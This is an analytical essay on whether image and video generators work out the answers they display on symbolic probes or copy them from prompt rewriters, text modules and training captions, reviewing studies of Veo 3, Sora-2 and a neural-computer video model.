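# Calculating or Copying: Testing Whether Generative Models Work Out the Answers They Show

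## How an answer can reach the screen

Image and video generators turn a written request, often together with a picture, into a new picture or clip. For years people judged the results mainly on how they looked and how closely they matched the request. Once generators could draw legible text, researchers also began to give them sums, strings to copy and lines of code to run. A short test item of this kind, with one exact answer, is a symbolic probe. Such probes appeal largely because anyone can check the result. But when the result is correct, the generator may have worked out the answer itself, or a language model attached to it may have worked it out and passed it to the generator to draw.

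A user might upload an image of a card that reads "17 + 28 = ?" above an empty box, with an instruction to fill in the box. The system returns the same card with "45" in the box. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a set of such test cards in *Pixel is All You Need*, each with a printed question and an empty answer box. Every card comes with the same instruction, which begins "Complete the task shown on the card", so the system can get the question only from the card's pixels. The returned picture doesn't show how the system produced the 45. To see how it could have done so, one needs to know the system's parts.

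### The parts and their order

A typical system has three core parts, which Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) describe for still images in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*. A text encoder, which is a pretrained language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The generator, today usually a network called a diffusion transformer, uses those vectors to produce a picture in a compressed numerical form called the latent. A decoder then expands the latent into pixels.

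The generator's conditioning is everything it receives besides random noise, which in the card task includes the card. In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to imitate a computer terminal. The model receives the opening frame twice, once compressed into a latent and once as features from a separate image encoder, along with the encoded caption. The text encoder may receive the card too. According to Chu and colleagues, the encoders of Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX.3-klein, two open image-editing models, take in the picture, while the encoder of FLUX.2-klein takes only text. This matters because an encoder that takes in the card is a language model that processes the whole question before the generator runs.

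Many products add another language model, a prompt rewriter, that expands the user's request before the encoder receives it. The rewriter can use the uploaded picture as well as the words. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the developer documentation for its image tool, describes a chat model that automatically revises the prompt. In its example, the model lengthens a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, specifies that the otter has the scarf, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". In a newer edition of the documentation, OpenAI pairs the language model GPT-6 Astra with a separate image model, GPT-Image-2.5.

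A unified multimodal model combines the language model and the generator in one network, or in a set of networks trained together, that produces both text and images. Some designs process text and image tokens in a single transformer, while others use separate encoders or expert sub-networks for understanding and for drawing. Many of these models can write out reasoning before they draw. Here, "text module" means the language model or encoder that turns the instruction into signals for the generator, whatever the design.

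For the card, then, the order runs: rewriter (if there is one), text module, generator, decoder. Language comes first and pixels come last.

### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models learn to make pictures by learning to clean up spoiled ones. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, sums the idea up as "noise in, data out". In flow matching, the version that many current systems use, the training procedure takes the latent of a real picture, x, and an equally large block of random numbers, ε, and blends them:

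z = (1 − σ)x + σε

At σ = 0 the blend is the clean picture and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The generator receives z, σ and the conditioning c. Training adjusts it until its output, v(z, σ, c), comes close to ε − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and travels the other way, lowering the noise level from σ to a smaller σ′ at each step:

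z′ = z + (σ′ − σ) v(z, σ, c)

If the prediction were perfect, one step would be enough, since going from σ = 1 to σ′ = 0 gives ε − (ε − x) = x. But many different pictures are compatible with the same block of noise, so at high noise the generator can do little better than point towards an average of them. The system therefore takes small steps and makes a new prediction at each one. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the usual number of steps as dozens, each guided by the encoded text.

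In the card example, the noise inside the box could at first become 45 just as easily as 54, or an image with no number at all. Only the conditioning and the generator's weights can narrow the possibilities. If the conditioning contains "45", in words or in encoded form, the generator only has to draw those two digits. If it contains only "17 + 28", the generator has to add the numbers or recall their sum. The training objective measures the distance between the predicted direction and the true one, so a 45 copied from a caption scores as well as a 45 that came from adding.

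### Five routes to the same 45

The generator may calculate the answer itself. In that case, it extracts the digits from the card's pixels, adds them somewhere in its layers or over the denoising steps, and draws the sum, 45, without any earlier component having produced that number.

The model may instead recall the answer. Training data from the web includes worksheets, flashcards and screenshots of calculators, and some of these may show this exact sum with its answer. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a very large collection could plausibly cover a good share of them. In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the report on an open image model, the Boogu Team (2026) warns more generally that popular test prompts and near-copies of them often end up in training data, so scores may reflect memorisation.

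Recalling 45 is not the same as calculating it, although both happen inside the generator. A generator that adds should do about as well on sums missing from its training data as on sums of the same size that the data contained, while one that only recalls should do worse on the missing sums. Chu and colleagues built this check into their training experiments by holding back a quarter of the source material for each task and testing on both trained and new items. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since long addition by hand also relies on memorised single-digit sums. It still counts as calculation because the procedure works on numbers the person has never added before.

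A rewriter can put the answer into the prompt. Given the card, it might expand the one-line instruction into a paragraph about layout, font and colours that ends by telling the image model to write 45 in the box. *Boogu-Image-0.1* presents this as a strength. The system's rewriter is partly meant to handle requests such as "draw the result of 7 × 8", which it turns into an explicit target before drawing starts.

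The text module can also arrive at 45 without a rewriter. In a unified model, it may write out reasoning that ends in 45, and that text then conditions the picture. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, describes Nano Banana Pro as using "Thinking" to follow complex instructions and render text.

The answer need not appear as written text. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained an encoder so that its output for a prompt about a cherry tree in winter also represents the bare, snow-covered branches that a rewriter would have described. Because the encoder had to be trained to do this, their work is not evidence that ordinary encoders supply the answers to sums. However, it does mean that the absence of a 45 from the prompt does not guarantee its absence from the conditioning.

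An answer can also come from a tool. If the language model in charge of the process has access to tools, it can send "17 + 28" to a calculator or run a line of Python and get 45 back. It can also search the web, for example to fill in a card that asks for a capital city. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning, tool use and live web search to image generation, and Google lists grounding in its search engine among the features of Nano Banana 2.1. The tool's result still has to pass through the prompt or the text module, so the generator gets the same kind of help that a rewriter provides.

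### Why generators draw what the text states

When the conditioning does contain the answer, a modern generator has had a lot of practice drawing it. Much of that practice comes from recaptioning, which replaces the short captions in training data with detailed machine-written ones. Betker, Goh and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, their account of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. They were not the first to train on synthetic captions, and they credit earlier work. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, also from 2023, likewise criticizes the captions that come with web images.

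Those captions are mostly "alt text", the description that a web page attaches to an image, and they can be very poor. In one of OpenAI's examples, the caption for a photograph of a bathtub was an advertisement for a plumbing retailer. Even accurate captions tend to omit the number, position and colour of objects, and any words visible in the picture. Betker and colleagues therefore built a captioner, a language model that takes an encoded image as input, and tuned it on a small set of long descriptions covering background, style, colour and visible text. They used it to caption every image in the training set, then trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. They included the human-written captions to guard against the generator adapting to quirks of the captioner, such as always opening with the same word.

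This works because of the training objective. Suppose a training picture shows a shop sign. If the caption mentions only a street, the text gives no help with the letters on the sign, and at high noise the generator can only predict a blur of possible signs. If the caption quotes the sign, the generator can lower its error by using the quotation. Over many millions of picture-caption pairs, training strengthens the link from stated words to drawn letters. *Boogu-Image-0.1* stresses that a generator is also unlikely to acquire a capability that its captions never describe.

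A good caption for a finished arithmetic worksheet will often contain the answers, because they are on the sheet. Training on such captions gives the generator practice in copying answers for the kind of material that a tester would later use. Zhuge and colleagues deliberately wrote the correct answer into roughly half of the captions for their arithmetic clips, so that the model would learn to draw the output string reliably.

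Recaptioning also gave developers a reason to add rewriters. A generator trained on long descriptions does worse with short prompts because they look unlike its training data. Betker and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, "upsample" each prompt into a description of 15 to 80 words. They did this to get richer pictures, but a language model that fills in details missing from a prompt can fill in the answer to a sum in the same way.

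### Native computation and conditioning-assisted performance

After an arithmetic test of their terminal model, Zhuge and colleagues argued that evaluations should separate "native computation" from "conditioning-assisted performance". In native computation, the part of the system under test derives the answer itself, and its conditioning does not contain the answer. Conditioning-assisted performance is success that depends on the conditioning containing the answer or most of the work towards it.

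In these definitions, "most of the work" covers a prompt that never mentions 45 but leaves nothing to calculate, because it explains that 7 + 8 makes 15, so the last digit is 5, and that the tens with the carried 1 make 4. Because the definitions refer to "the part under test", the verdict can depend on which part of the system is tested. If a unified model's text module derives the 45, that counts as assistance when the generator is under test, but people disagree about whether the answer is native to the model as a whole.

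Recall is neither calculating nor copying, because the generator does not derive the answer and the conditioning does not contain it. To show that a generator calculated an answer, a tester therefore has to keep the answer out of the conditioning and use items that were not in the training data. Calculating and copying also describe how a generator reached a particular correct answer, not what it is able to do. A generator that can add might still copy a 45 when the prompt supplies one.

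Earlier tests did not always make this distinction. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used twelve types of prompt, seven of which state the exact number of objects to draw, such as "7 kangaroos". Drawing exactly seven kangaroos is a real skill, but the model does not have to work out the number. The label "numerical reasoning" was still fair under the paper's definition, which comes from research on numerical cognition and includes grasping a quantity independently of the objects that make it up.

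### What depends on the difference

Suppose a system fills in nine cards out of ten correctly. If a rewriter supplied the answers, the score measures the rewriter and the generator together. A developer who downloads the generator and runs it alone, perhaps to save the cost of a language-model call for every image, has no reason to expect the same score. Some services let users turn the rewriter on or off. Chu and colleagues used an Alibaba interface where a single setting does this for the same image or video model, so two customers can use the same model and only one of them have the rewriter on.

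How well the score predicts performance on new problems also depends on where the answers come from. If the generator recalls them from its training data, the score gives little reason to expect correct answers to sums outside that data. If a language model or calculator supplies them, the generator can show correct answers to whatever problems that system can solve, which may be a very wide range, until the answers become too long to draw cleanly.

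The route an answer took also determines what to repair. Suppose the correct sum is 45. If the box shows "44" and the rewritten prompt also contained 44, the system needs a better language model to rewrite prompts, and more training for the generator would not help. If the prompt contained 45 and the box shows "4S", the generator drew the answer incorrectly. If the conditioning contained no answer and the box is empty, the generator may have failed to read the question, add the numbers or write the result, and the empty box alone is not enough to tell which.

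## The view that the whole system is what should be tested

One view of symbolic probes is that a tester should score the whole service, with its rewriter, text module and tools all running. The person who asked for the filled-in card sent a request to that service and got a picture back. They usually don't need to know which component produced a wrong answer, though a developer who has to repair it does.

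### The case for testing the system

Much of the case for testing the whole system concerns how it is designed. Language models already do arithmetic well, so a company that wants correct sums in its pictures has little reason to teach a diffusion model to add too. The language model can work out what the picture should show, and the generator can draw it. On this view, it makes little sense to fault the generator for failing to add without the language model, since the system doesn't need the generator to add.

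Removing the rewriter also leaves the generator with short prompts, which suit its training less well. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, switching off the rewriter for Google's video model Veo may lower the clips' quality and how closely they match the prompt. A generator tested alone may therefore score low partly because it rarely gets such prompts in normal use.

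Outsiders often have to test the whole system anyway. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026), a study of reasoning in video models, covers six models, and its testers could exclude built-in rewriting from only three: Wan2.2, whose weights are public, and Wan2.5 and Wan2.6-Flash, which have a switch for it. They had to test Kling 2.5, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 as the companies served them.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation*, go further and argue that a language model should do the reasoning for the generator. When they asked BAGEL, an open unified model, for four apples, it drew five, yet it counted five correctly when asked to check the picture. Checking seemed to be easier than drawing, so they built a system in which the language model checks a plan before the generator starts. The language model first drafts the scene as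 a grid of visual tokens, coarse codes for what goes where. It then compares the draft with the prompt and writes down what is wrong, such as a missing object. The generator receives the prompt, the draft and the critique.

Ren and colleagues froze the generator, an open diffusion model called SANA, and trained only the language model and the connector between the two. On GenEval, which checks pictures for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the overall score rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Plain prompt rewriting and the draft without the critique each reached only 0.82. Counting improved most, from 0.65 with the bare prompt to 0.72 with rewriting and 0.90 with the full method.

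This is good evidence for dividing the work, at least when arranging a scene. It provides little evidence about arithmetic, because GenEval's counting prompts state how many objects to draw. It also shows how much a system's score can change while the generator's weights stay the same.

### Veo 3 as a black box

In September 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly took the system view in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They asked whether video models are developing a general understanding of vision, much as language models did with text. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no training for the task. The researchers gave Veo 3 an opening frame and a written instruction, and it returned an eight-second clip.

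They analysed 18,384 videos. For each of 62 qualitative tasks, they made twelve clips and judged them themselves. They took any success as a sign that the ability exists, and a success rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable. Veo 3 removed noise from a photograph in all twelve clips, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. The other 17,640 videos covered seven quantitative tasks: edge detection, segmentation, object extraction, image editing, mazes, symmetry and visual analogies. Results varied considerably within these tasks too. In the analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations.

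Every request went through Google's cloud interface, where a language model rewrites prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues disclosed this and treated rewriter and generator as "a single black-box entity". They also acknowledged that the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as a 4×4 Sudoku that Veo 3 completed in two thirds of its clips. This matters because, of all the tasks that Veo 3 often solved, the Sudoku is the closest to a symbolic probe, with one exact answer written in digits. Even with the rewriter, Veo 3 produced invented text when asked to solve a set of linear equations on a blackboard.

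### Testing the language model alone

Wiedemer and colleagues wanted to make a stronger claim about the visual tasks, so they ran a control. They gave the input image to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest language models at the time, and found that it could not reliably solve robot navigation, mazes or symmetry. If the language model can't solve a maze, it presumably can't have supplied the generator with the route.

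In the maze task, a red circle must move along white paths to a green one, and a program checks each frame of the clip for illegal moves. Veo 3 produced at least one valid clip in ten attempts for 78% of the 5×5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally struggled with mazes shown as images, even though the researchers had changed the start and end markers to squares to make the grid easier for it to read. When they gave it the mazes as text instead, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9×9 grids.

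The symmetry task shows a coloured pattern on the left half of a 10×16 grid, and Veo must mirror it onto the right half. One wrong cell counts as failure. With the best of ten prompts, Veo 3 solved 48% of the recognisable shapes and 68% of the random patterns in a single attempt, judged by the best frame of each clip. With the worst prompts, these rates fell to 8% and 4%. In robot navigation, seven of the twelve clips succeeded. Wiedemer and colleagues give no scores for Gemini on symmetry or robot navigation, so it is hard to tell how badly it failed there.

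The control does rule out the possibility that a language model no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro solves nearly every maze from the picture and dictates the route. The comparison with Veo 2 is further evidence against this. An earlier edition of the Veo documentation, Google Cloud's *关闭提示重写器* ("Turn off the prompt rewriter"), lists the rewriter as on by default for both Veo 2 and the preview of Veo 3 that Wiedemer and colleagues tested. Veo 2 therefore probably had similar help, but it still failed, mostly by making illegal moves early in the clip. Much of the improvement is presumably in the generator, although a generator can also improve by getting better at following a dictated route.

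The control doesn't rule out other explanations. The actual rewriter may be a different model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it works under different instructions. Google Cloud calls it only "Gemini", without a version, and doesn't say whether it receives the opening frame.

"Reliably" is also a weak standard to set against a score that allows ten attempts. Suppose each attempt gets a fresh rewrite, and the rewriter finds the route with probability p. The chance of at least one correct route in ten attempts is

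1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 78% when p is only about 14%. A language model that fails six times out of seven is hardly reliable. It could still supply enough routes to account for Veo 3's maze score, if the mazes were equally hard and the generator followed the routes faithfully. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are*, a press account of the study, lost this distinction by reporting that the language model alone can't solve the tasks.

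A rewriter may also help without solving the problem. For the robot, it might add that the path turns left around a barrier. For the grid, it could say that each coloured cell reappears at the same distance on the other side of the axis. The generator would still have to work out the rest, and perhaps neither part could solve the problem alone. Detecting this would require testing the generator by itself as well as the language model, but Google Cloud's current instructions for switching the rewriter off cover only Veo 2.

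The researchers may have had a more direct check available for two of the three tasks. According to Google Cloud, the interface returns the rewritten prompt if the original has fewer than 30 words. The robot prompt and the main symmetry prompt are both under that limit, so the researchers could probably have read what the rewriter added. The maze and Sudoku prompts are too long.

The control is also out of date. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave language models pictures of 100 mazes and asked for the exact shortest path. GPT-5.5 solved 96 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79, typically by converting the picture into a grid of text and then trying routes step by step in words. By November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 97.8% of the maze pictures in *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) in a single response, and GPT-6.1 solved 89.3%.

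If a video system uses a current language model to rewrite prompts, it is therefore no longer safe to assume that the language model would fail the task. Its success depends a lot on how much it may reason before it answers. With added reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes, and eight of those had few or no walls.

### Sora-2 on written problems

The most striking system-level scores on symbolic tasks came two months after the Veo 3 study, in *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave mathematics problems to Sora-2, OpenAI's video model, which also generates sound. Each problem appeared in both the prompt and a reference image. Sora-2 had to write out a solution on screen and speak the final answer. GPT-4o, a language model, then marked the transcribed speech and the last frame separately.

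| Test | Sora-2, spoken answer | Sora-2, last frame | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 98.9% | 75.7% | 98.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 92.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 46.7% | 38.3% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 36.7% | 33.3% | 88.0% |

On school problems, the answers Sora-2 spoke were as accurate as those of a leading language model, but the answers shown in the last frame of its videos were much less accurate. Some of the gap may come from the marking, since GPT-4o agreed with human markers on 97.7% of the spoken answers but only 89.6% of the frames. Tong and colleagues suspect the main cause is that Sora-2 has trouble writing legibly. If so, the system often had the right answer but failed to show it on screen, which would be odd if the generator had produced that answer by writing out the steps.

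Tong and colleagues present video generation as a promising way to reason, but they suspect that a hidden prompt rewriter, rather than the video generator, does Sora-2's mathematics. This is partly because another video model, Wan 2.5, scored close to zero once they switched its rewriter off. Sora-2's written steps were often wrong even when its answer was right. Its scores held up on problems with changed numbers, which is evidence against memorised answers, but a language model rewriting the prompts would pass that test too.

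Their geometry puzzles produced the opposite pattern. In one, Sora-2 had to extend three lines and mark which of five labelled points they meet at. The last frame showed the right point 70% of the time, but the voice named it only 22% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 22%. If a language model had solved the puzzle and passed on the answer, the voice should also have named the right point more often. Correct answers in mathematics and in this puzzle therefore seem to come from different parts of the system, a difference that Sora-2's overall average of 49.8% doesn't show.

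### What a system-level score supports

A score for the whole system measures the share of items for which the service returned correct answers, with a particular setup on a particular date. That is enough for someone choosing between two products or deciding whether to trust one with a worksheet. Chu and colleagues found that rewriters often supply the answer, but that doesn't matter to these users.

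A low score is weaker evidence, because the same system may do better when the task looks different. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3.1 on sketches of a ball rolling down ramps towards one of three buckets. It predicted the right bucket 41.3% of the time. After an image editor had turned the sketches into realistic photographs of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, it was right 59.3% of the time. The researchers had checked that the edits didn't make the problem easier.

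Wiedemer and colleagues make a similar point when they call their scores a lower bound on the model's true capabilities. That is reasonable for the whole system. But the scores may overstate or understate what the generator can do alone, because a rewriter can raise them above what the generator could reach unaided.

The title of their paper is a claim about video models, and they suggest that a video model can reason from frame to frame much as a language model reasons in written steps. No black-box score can establish this, so their argument depends on the Gemini control. The control makes the claim plausible for mazes and symmetry, but they don't insist on it for the Sudoku.

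A system's score doesn't carry over once any part changes. Google could switch the rewriter to a stronger Gemini model without changing Veo, and the Sudoku results might improve. Anyone comparing scores from different months would therefore need to know the versions of both the rewriter and the video model, but Google Cloud's documentation gives only the video model's version.

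## The view that the generator only draws answers it is given

Another view of symbolic probes is that today's generators draw symbols well but barely calculate on their own, so a correct sum on the screen most likely came from the conditioning. Zhuge and colleagues defend a careful version of this view in *Neural Computers*, the study that separated native computation from conditioning-assisted performance. They call current models "strong renderers and conditionable interfaces rather than native reasoners".

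Arithmetic was a side test for Zhuge and colleagues, a team from Meta AI and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. They wanted to know whether a neural network can act as a computer. Clark (2026) presented the paper through the same question in *Import AI 456*, his newsletter on AI research. Their short abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR doesn't mention arithmetic.

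### A video model in place of a computer

When someone types "print(17 + 28)" on an ordinary computer, a Python interpreter runs the line and the terminal displays 45. An AI agent can type the line instead of a person, but the interpreter still does the sum. Zhuge and colleagues want to do without the interpreter and the operating system, so that a single network takes in the keystrokes and produces the next screen. They write the idea as two steps:

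hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current screen, uₜ is the user's input, and hₜ is the network's internal state, which must also serve as its memory. F updates the state, and G draws the next screen from it. The ~ means that G samples from a range of likely screens. No program runs outside the network, so the 45 must come from F unless it was already in u. If an outside language model put it in u, the network isn't working as a computer, however good the screen looks.

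The prototype does less than the formula describes. Zhuge and colleagues took Wan2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba, and trained it further on recordings of terminals. The clip's latent serves as h, and the diffusion transformer serves as F. The user's input is a caption given to the model before it starts, so nobody types while the clip runs.

The researchers prepared two sets of recordings and trained a separate model on each. For the first, they cut public recordings of terminal sessions into 823,989 clips of about five seconds, about 1,100 hours in total. For the second, they wrote roughly 250,000 scripts, ran them in isolated environments and kept about half of the resulting recordings. About 78,000 of these showed everyday tasks, such as installing packages, and about 50,000 showed mathematics in Python. They used one font and a fixed window size throughout so that differences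 in typography wouldn't affect the results.

Captions in the scripted set are taken directly from the scripts. One lists the keystrokes for starting Python, storing the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9, printing them and exiting. It doesn't contain the squares, so the generator has to produce all nine. About half of the arithmetic captions, by contrast, include the correct answer.

### Four scores on 100 problems

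For the arithmetic probe, Zhuge and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of the training data and randomly selected 100 of them for the test. They describe the problems as basic operations that people answer instantly, but they don't break them down by type or by the size of the numbers. Wan2.1 solved none of the 100, the trained model solved 4, Google's Veo 3.1 solved 2, and Sora 2 solved 71. With so few problems, the differences among the three low scores mean very little.

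Before the extra training, Wan2.1 produced garbled terminal text, so its score of zero isn't really evidence about arithmetic. A generator that can't write legibly can't show an answer even if it has one. The researchers measured the accuracy of the text on the scripted recordings by running text-recognition software on up to five frames of each clip and comparing the result with the real recording. Character accuracy rose from 3% before training to 54% after 60,000 steps, and the share of lines that matched exactly rose from 1% to 31%.

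The trained model's 4% is more informative, since that model can write at least some lines correctly. Text at the ordinary size of 13 pixels also stayed sharp when the researchers compressed real terminal frames into latents and expanded them again, so the decoder isn't the obstacle. But two in three of the model's lines still contain some error, so a low score on the probe could partly reflect bad writing.

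### From 4% to 83% without new training

When Zhuge and colleagues then gave the trained model fuller prompts for the arithmetic tasks, which they call reprompting, accuracy rose from 4% to 83%. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so it can't have learned any arithmetic in between. Either it already had an ability that the plain prompts didn't bring out, or the fuller prompts supplied the answers.

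Trouble writing digits is unlikely to explain most of the original failures, because the model can put the right digits on the screen 83 times in 100 but originally got only 4 right.

Zhuge and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the prompts, because reprompting can supply strong hints or even pass the calculation to an outside text system. They therefore take the 83% as evidence that the prompt can control what the model shows ("steerability") and that the model draws faithfully. They decline to treat it as a clear demonstration that the generator does arithmetic. They deserve credit for this, since the stronger claim would have better supported the case for a neural computer.

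Their written account doesn't give the number of reprompts that stated the finished answer. The scores allow a rough estimate, though. Suppose that a stated answer was the only thing that helped, that the model drew every stated answer perfectly, and that it still solved 4% of the remaining problems. If a is the share of reprompts with the correct answer, then

a + 0.04(1 − a) = 0.83

which makes a about 0.82. Under these assumptions, then, at least 82 of every 100 reprompts must have stated the answer, and more if the model sometimes drew it wrongly. Anyone with the prompts could check this by counting. If the true number turned out to be much lower, then hints that stopped short of the answer must have helped too, and the generator may have finished some of the sums itself.

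A more direct check would be to run the same fuller prompts with only the answer removed, but Zhuge and colleagues don't report doing this. Without that check, we can't tell whether the 83% reflects prompts that gave the answer or prompts that made the task clearer. They allow for both explanations when they write that much of the apparent gain in reasoning can come from "better specification and instruction-following".

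### What the captions taught the model to do

Their interpretation is based partly on the training captions. Half of the arithmetic clips had captions that stated the answer. For those clips, the model could copy the answer from the caption, which works for any sum and is presumably much easier to learn than adding. A prompt that states the answer therefore gives the model the same task as those clips did.

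The model could have learned arithmetic from the recordings with the other half of the captions. If those captions contained no answers, there were some 25,000 recordings that showed the correct result on the screen but not in the text. After training on them, the model still solved only 4% of new problems. This is decent evidence that a generator doesn't learn arithmetic just from seeing many correct sums, at least with this amount of data.

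The study has no comparison model trained on captions without answers. Such a model couldn't have relied on copying, so it might have learned more arithmetic. It's also unclear how well the trained model did on problems it had already seen. A high score would suggest that it had memorised sums, and a low one that it had barely learned to connect a sum with its result.

The way generators are usually trained may also do little to make them get digits right. The training error covers the whole clip, and most of a terminal window is background. A wrong last digit in a sum, such as a 6 instead of a 5, changes very few pixels. Zhuge and colleagues found a similar problem with their measures of picture quality. At a font size of 6 pixels, the text was visibly blurred, but the scores stayed high because the background dominated them.

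Those scores levelled off after about 25,000 training steps and had hardly changed by 460,000. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that further progress depends more on the quality and pacing of the recordings than on the size of the model. That may be right for picture quality, but they don't report how accuracy on the sums changed over the same period.

### Captions that spell out the screen

Another of their experiments, on the public recordings, supports the same reading. A language model wrote three kinds of caption for each clip: a "semantic" summary of what happens, a "regular" caption with the main commands and outputs, and a "detailed" caption that transcribes much of the screen, including its colours. The researchers then measured how closely the generated clips matched the real ones with each kind of caption.

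| Caption | Average length | Match with the real clip (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 55 words | 21.90 dB |
| Regular | 52 words | 23.63 dB |
| Detailed | 76 words | 26.89 dB |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, rises as the squared difference between two pictures falls:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / E)

where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared error. The gain of 4.99 dB from semantic to detailed captions means that the typical error fell to about a third. Length alone can't explain this, since the regular captions were slightly shorter than the semantic ones and still gave a better match. The useful part seems to be the literal text, which tells the generator which characters to put where.

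Literal captions can also contain information that no generator could work out. In one of the public recordings, the user runs the "date" command, and the caption quotes the full output, down to the second. A network cannot calculate when somebody made a recording in 2021, so if it draws the right time, it must have copied the time from the caption or memorized the clip.

This experiment supports the view less strongly than the reprompting result does. Any generator, including one that can calculate, should match a recording better when it has more information about it. PSNR also measures pixels, so a clip can score well even if it shows a wrong number. The finding shows that these models make good use of literal text, but it doesn't establish what they can do without it.

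Arguably stronger evidence comes from the other half of the study, in which Zhuge and colleagues trained models to imitate a desktop. The model had to show the mouse cursor in the right place. Given the cursor's exact coordinates, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time, and a richer encoding of the coordinates raised this to 13.5%. When the researchers instead supplied small pictures of the cursor, already in position for each frame, accuracy reached 98.7%.

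The coordinates determine where the cursor should go, so the model had the necessary information in every version. It failed when it had to turn two numbers into a place on the screen, and succeeded when someone had already done that for it. Although this task isn't arithmetic and the pictures also changed the model's training data, the results follow the same pattern as the sums, and the missing step is even simpler.

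### Explaining Sora 2

Zhuge and colleagues offer three possible explanations for Sora 2's score of 71%, which would be surprising if generators barely calculate. Sora 2 may have a stronger base model, trained on similar material, that really has learned arithmetic. It may have been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs and could teach mathematics that ordinary diffusion training doesn't. Or a language model may work out the answer and put it in the prompt, so that the generator only has to draw it. The 71% would be conditioning-assisted only in this last case.

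Zhuge and colleagues write that their results "most strongly favor the third approach", but they are referring to ways to raise scores on the probe. The evidence for the third hypothesis as an explanation of Sora 2 is weaker. Reprompting raised their own model's score by 79 points, more than the 67 points by which Sora 2 originally led it, so a rewriter could account for the whole difference. However, they don't report testing Sora 2 without its rewriting or examining the prompts its generator received, so they haven't shown that it does.

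Their evidence against the other two explanations is weak. Training Wan2.1 on similar data, 50,000 mathematics recordings, only raised its score from 0% to 4%, but a stronger base model might have learned more from it. They also write that better conditioning produced larger gains than "the RL pipeline we tested", but they give no score for that pipeline, in the main text or the appendix, and don't describe what it rewarded or how long it ran. A reader can't tell whether reinforcement learning failed after a serious attempt or was only tried briefly.

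Tong and colleagues saw faulty working beside Sora-2's correct answers, which gives this view some outside support. One would expect such errors if the generator were given the answer and had to make up the steps.

Google's video models also normally run with a rewriter, so if Zhuge and colleagues used Veo 3.1 in its normal form, a language model probably processed these sums too. Yet Veo got only two right. Its rewriter may describe the terminal without solving the problem, or its generator may garble the answer it receives. In either case, a rewriter isn't enough for a high score. The third hypothesis therefore requires Sora 2's rewriter to solve the sums and state the results, and its generator to copy them accurately.

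Zhuge and colleagues don't seem fully settled on this. Later in the paper, they take Sora 2's result to suggest that "some terminal symbolic reasoning is already possible in modern video generators", which is much closer to the first hypothesis. On their evidence, I think the rewriter is the most likely of the three explanations, but it is far from established.

### How far the view extends

Zhuge and colleagues limit their conclusion to current prototypes. They accept that video models may reason in more natural scenes, citing the Veo 3 study by Wiedemer and colleagues, and they expect reasoning to improve quickly as video models do. But they doubt that larger versions of today's generators will be enough for a dependable neural computer.

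Today's generators work with continuous quantities, in which 45 and 46 can lie very close together, whereas a conventional computer builds everything from exact, discrete operations. As a remedy, Zhuge and colleagues suggest a different kind of network. They conjecture that a neural computer may also need discrete operations, which it could combine and whose results one could verify. They say that this is a guess and that none of their experiments test it.

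The study cannot support the wider claim that generators in general only draw the answers they receive, because its main evidence comes from one base model and one way of writing captions. The researchers already describe that model as having been state of the art "at the time of our experiments". The claim would be more convincing if stronger generators also failed, but a single generator that reliably solved new problems, with no trace of the answers in its conditioning, would refute it.

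## The view that generators can compute in their own way

Most symbolic probes consist of text, which suits language models. A third view is that these probes can miss computation that generators do themselves. Supporters cite puzzles that are hard to put into words and the pictures that form partway through denoising. Since November 2026, they can also cite small generators that solve written arithmetic without a text module.

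### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

The puzzle in which Sora-2 marked the right meeting point of three lines but named the wrong option comes from a set by Tong and colleagues, which has 21 types of "eyeballing" puzzle with 50 examples of each. The solver judges a position by eye, such as the centre of a circle or the path of a reflected ray, and chooses among five options, so guessing would get 20% right. Sora-2 usually had to draw the construction, mark an option in red and say its label aloud, while the language models answered in text.

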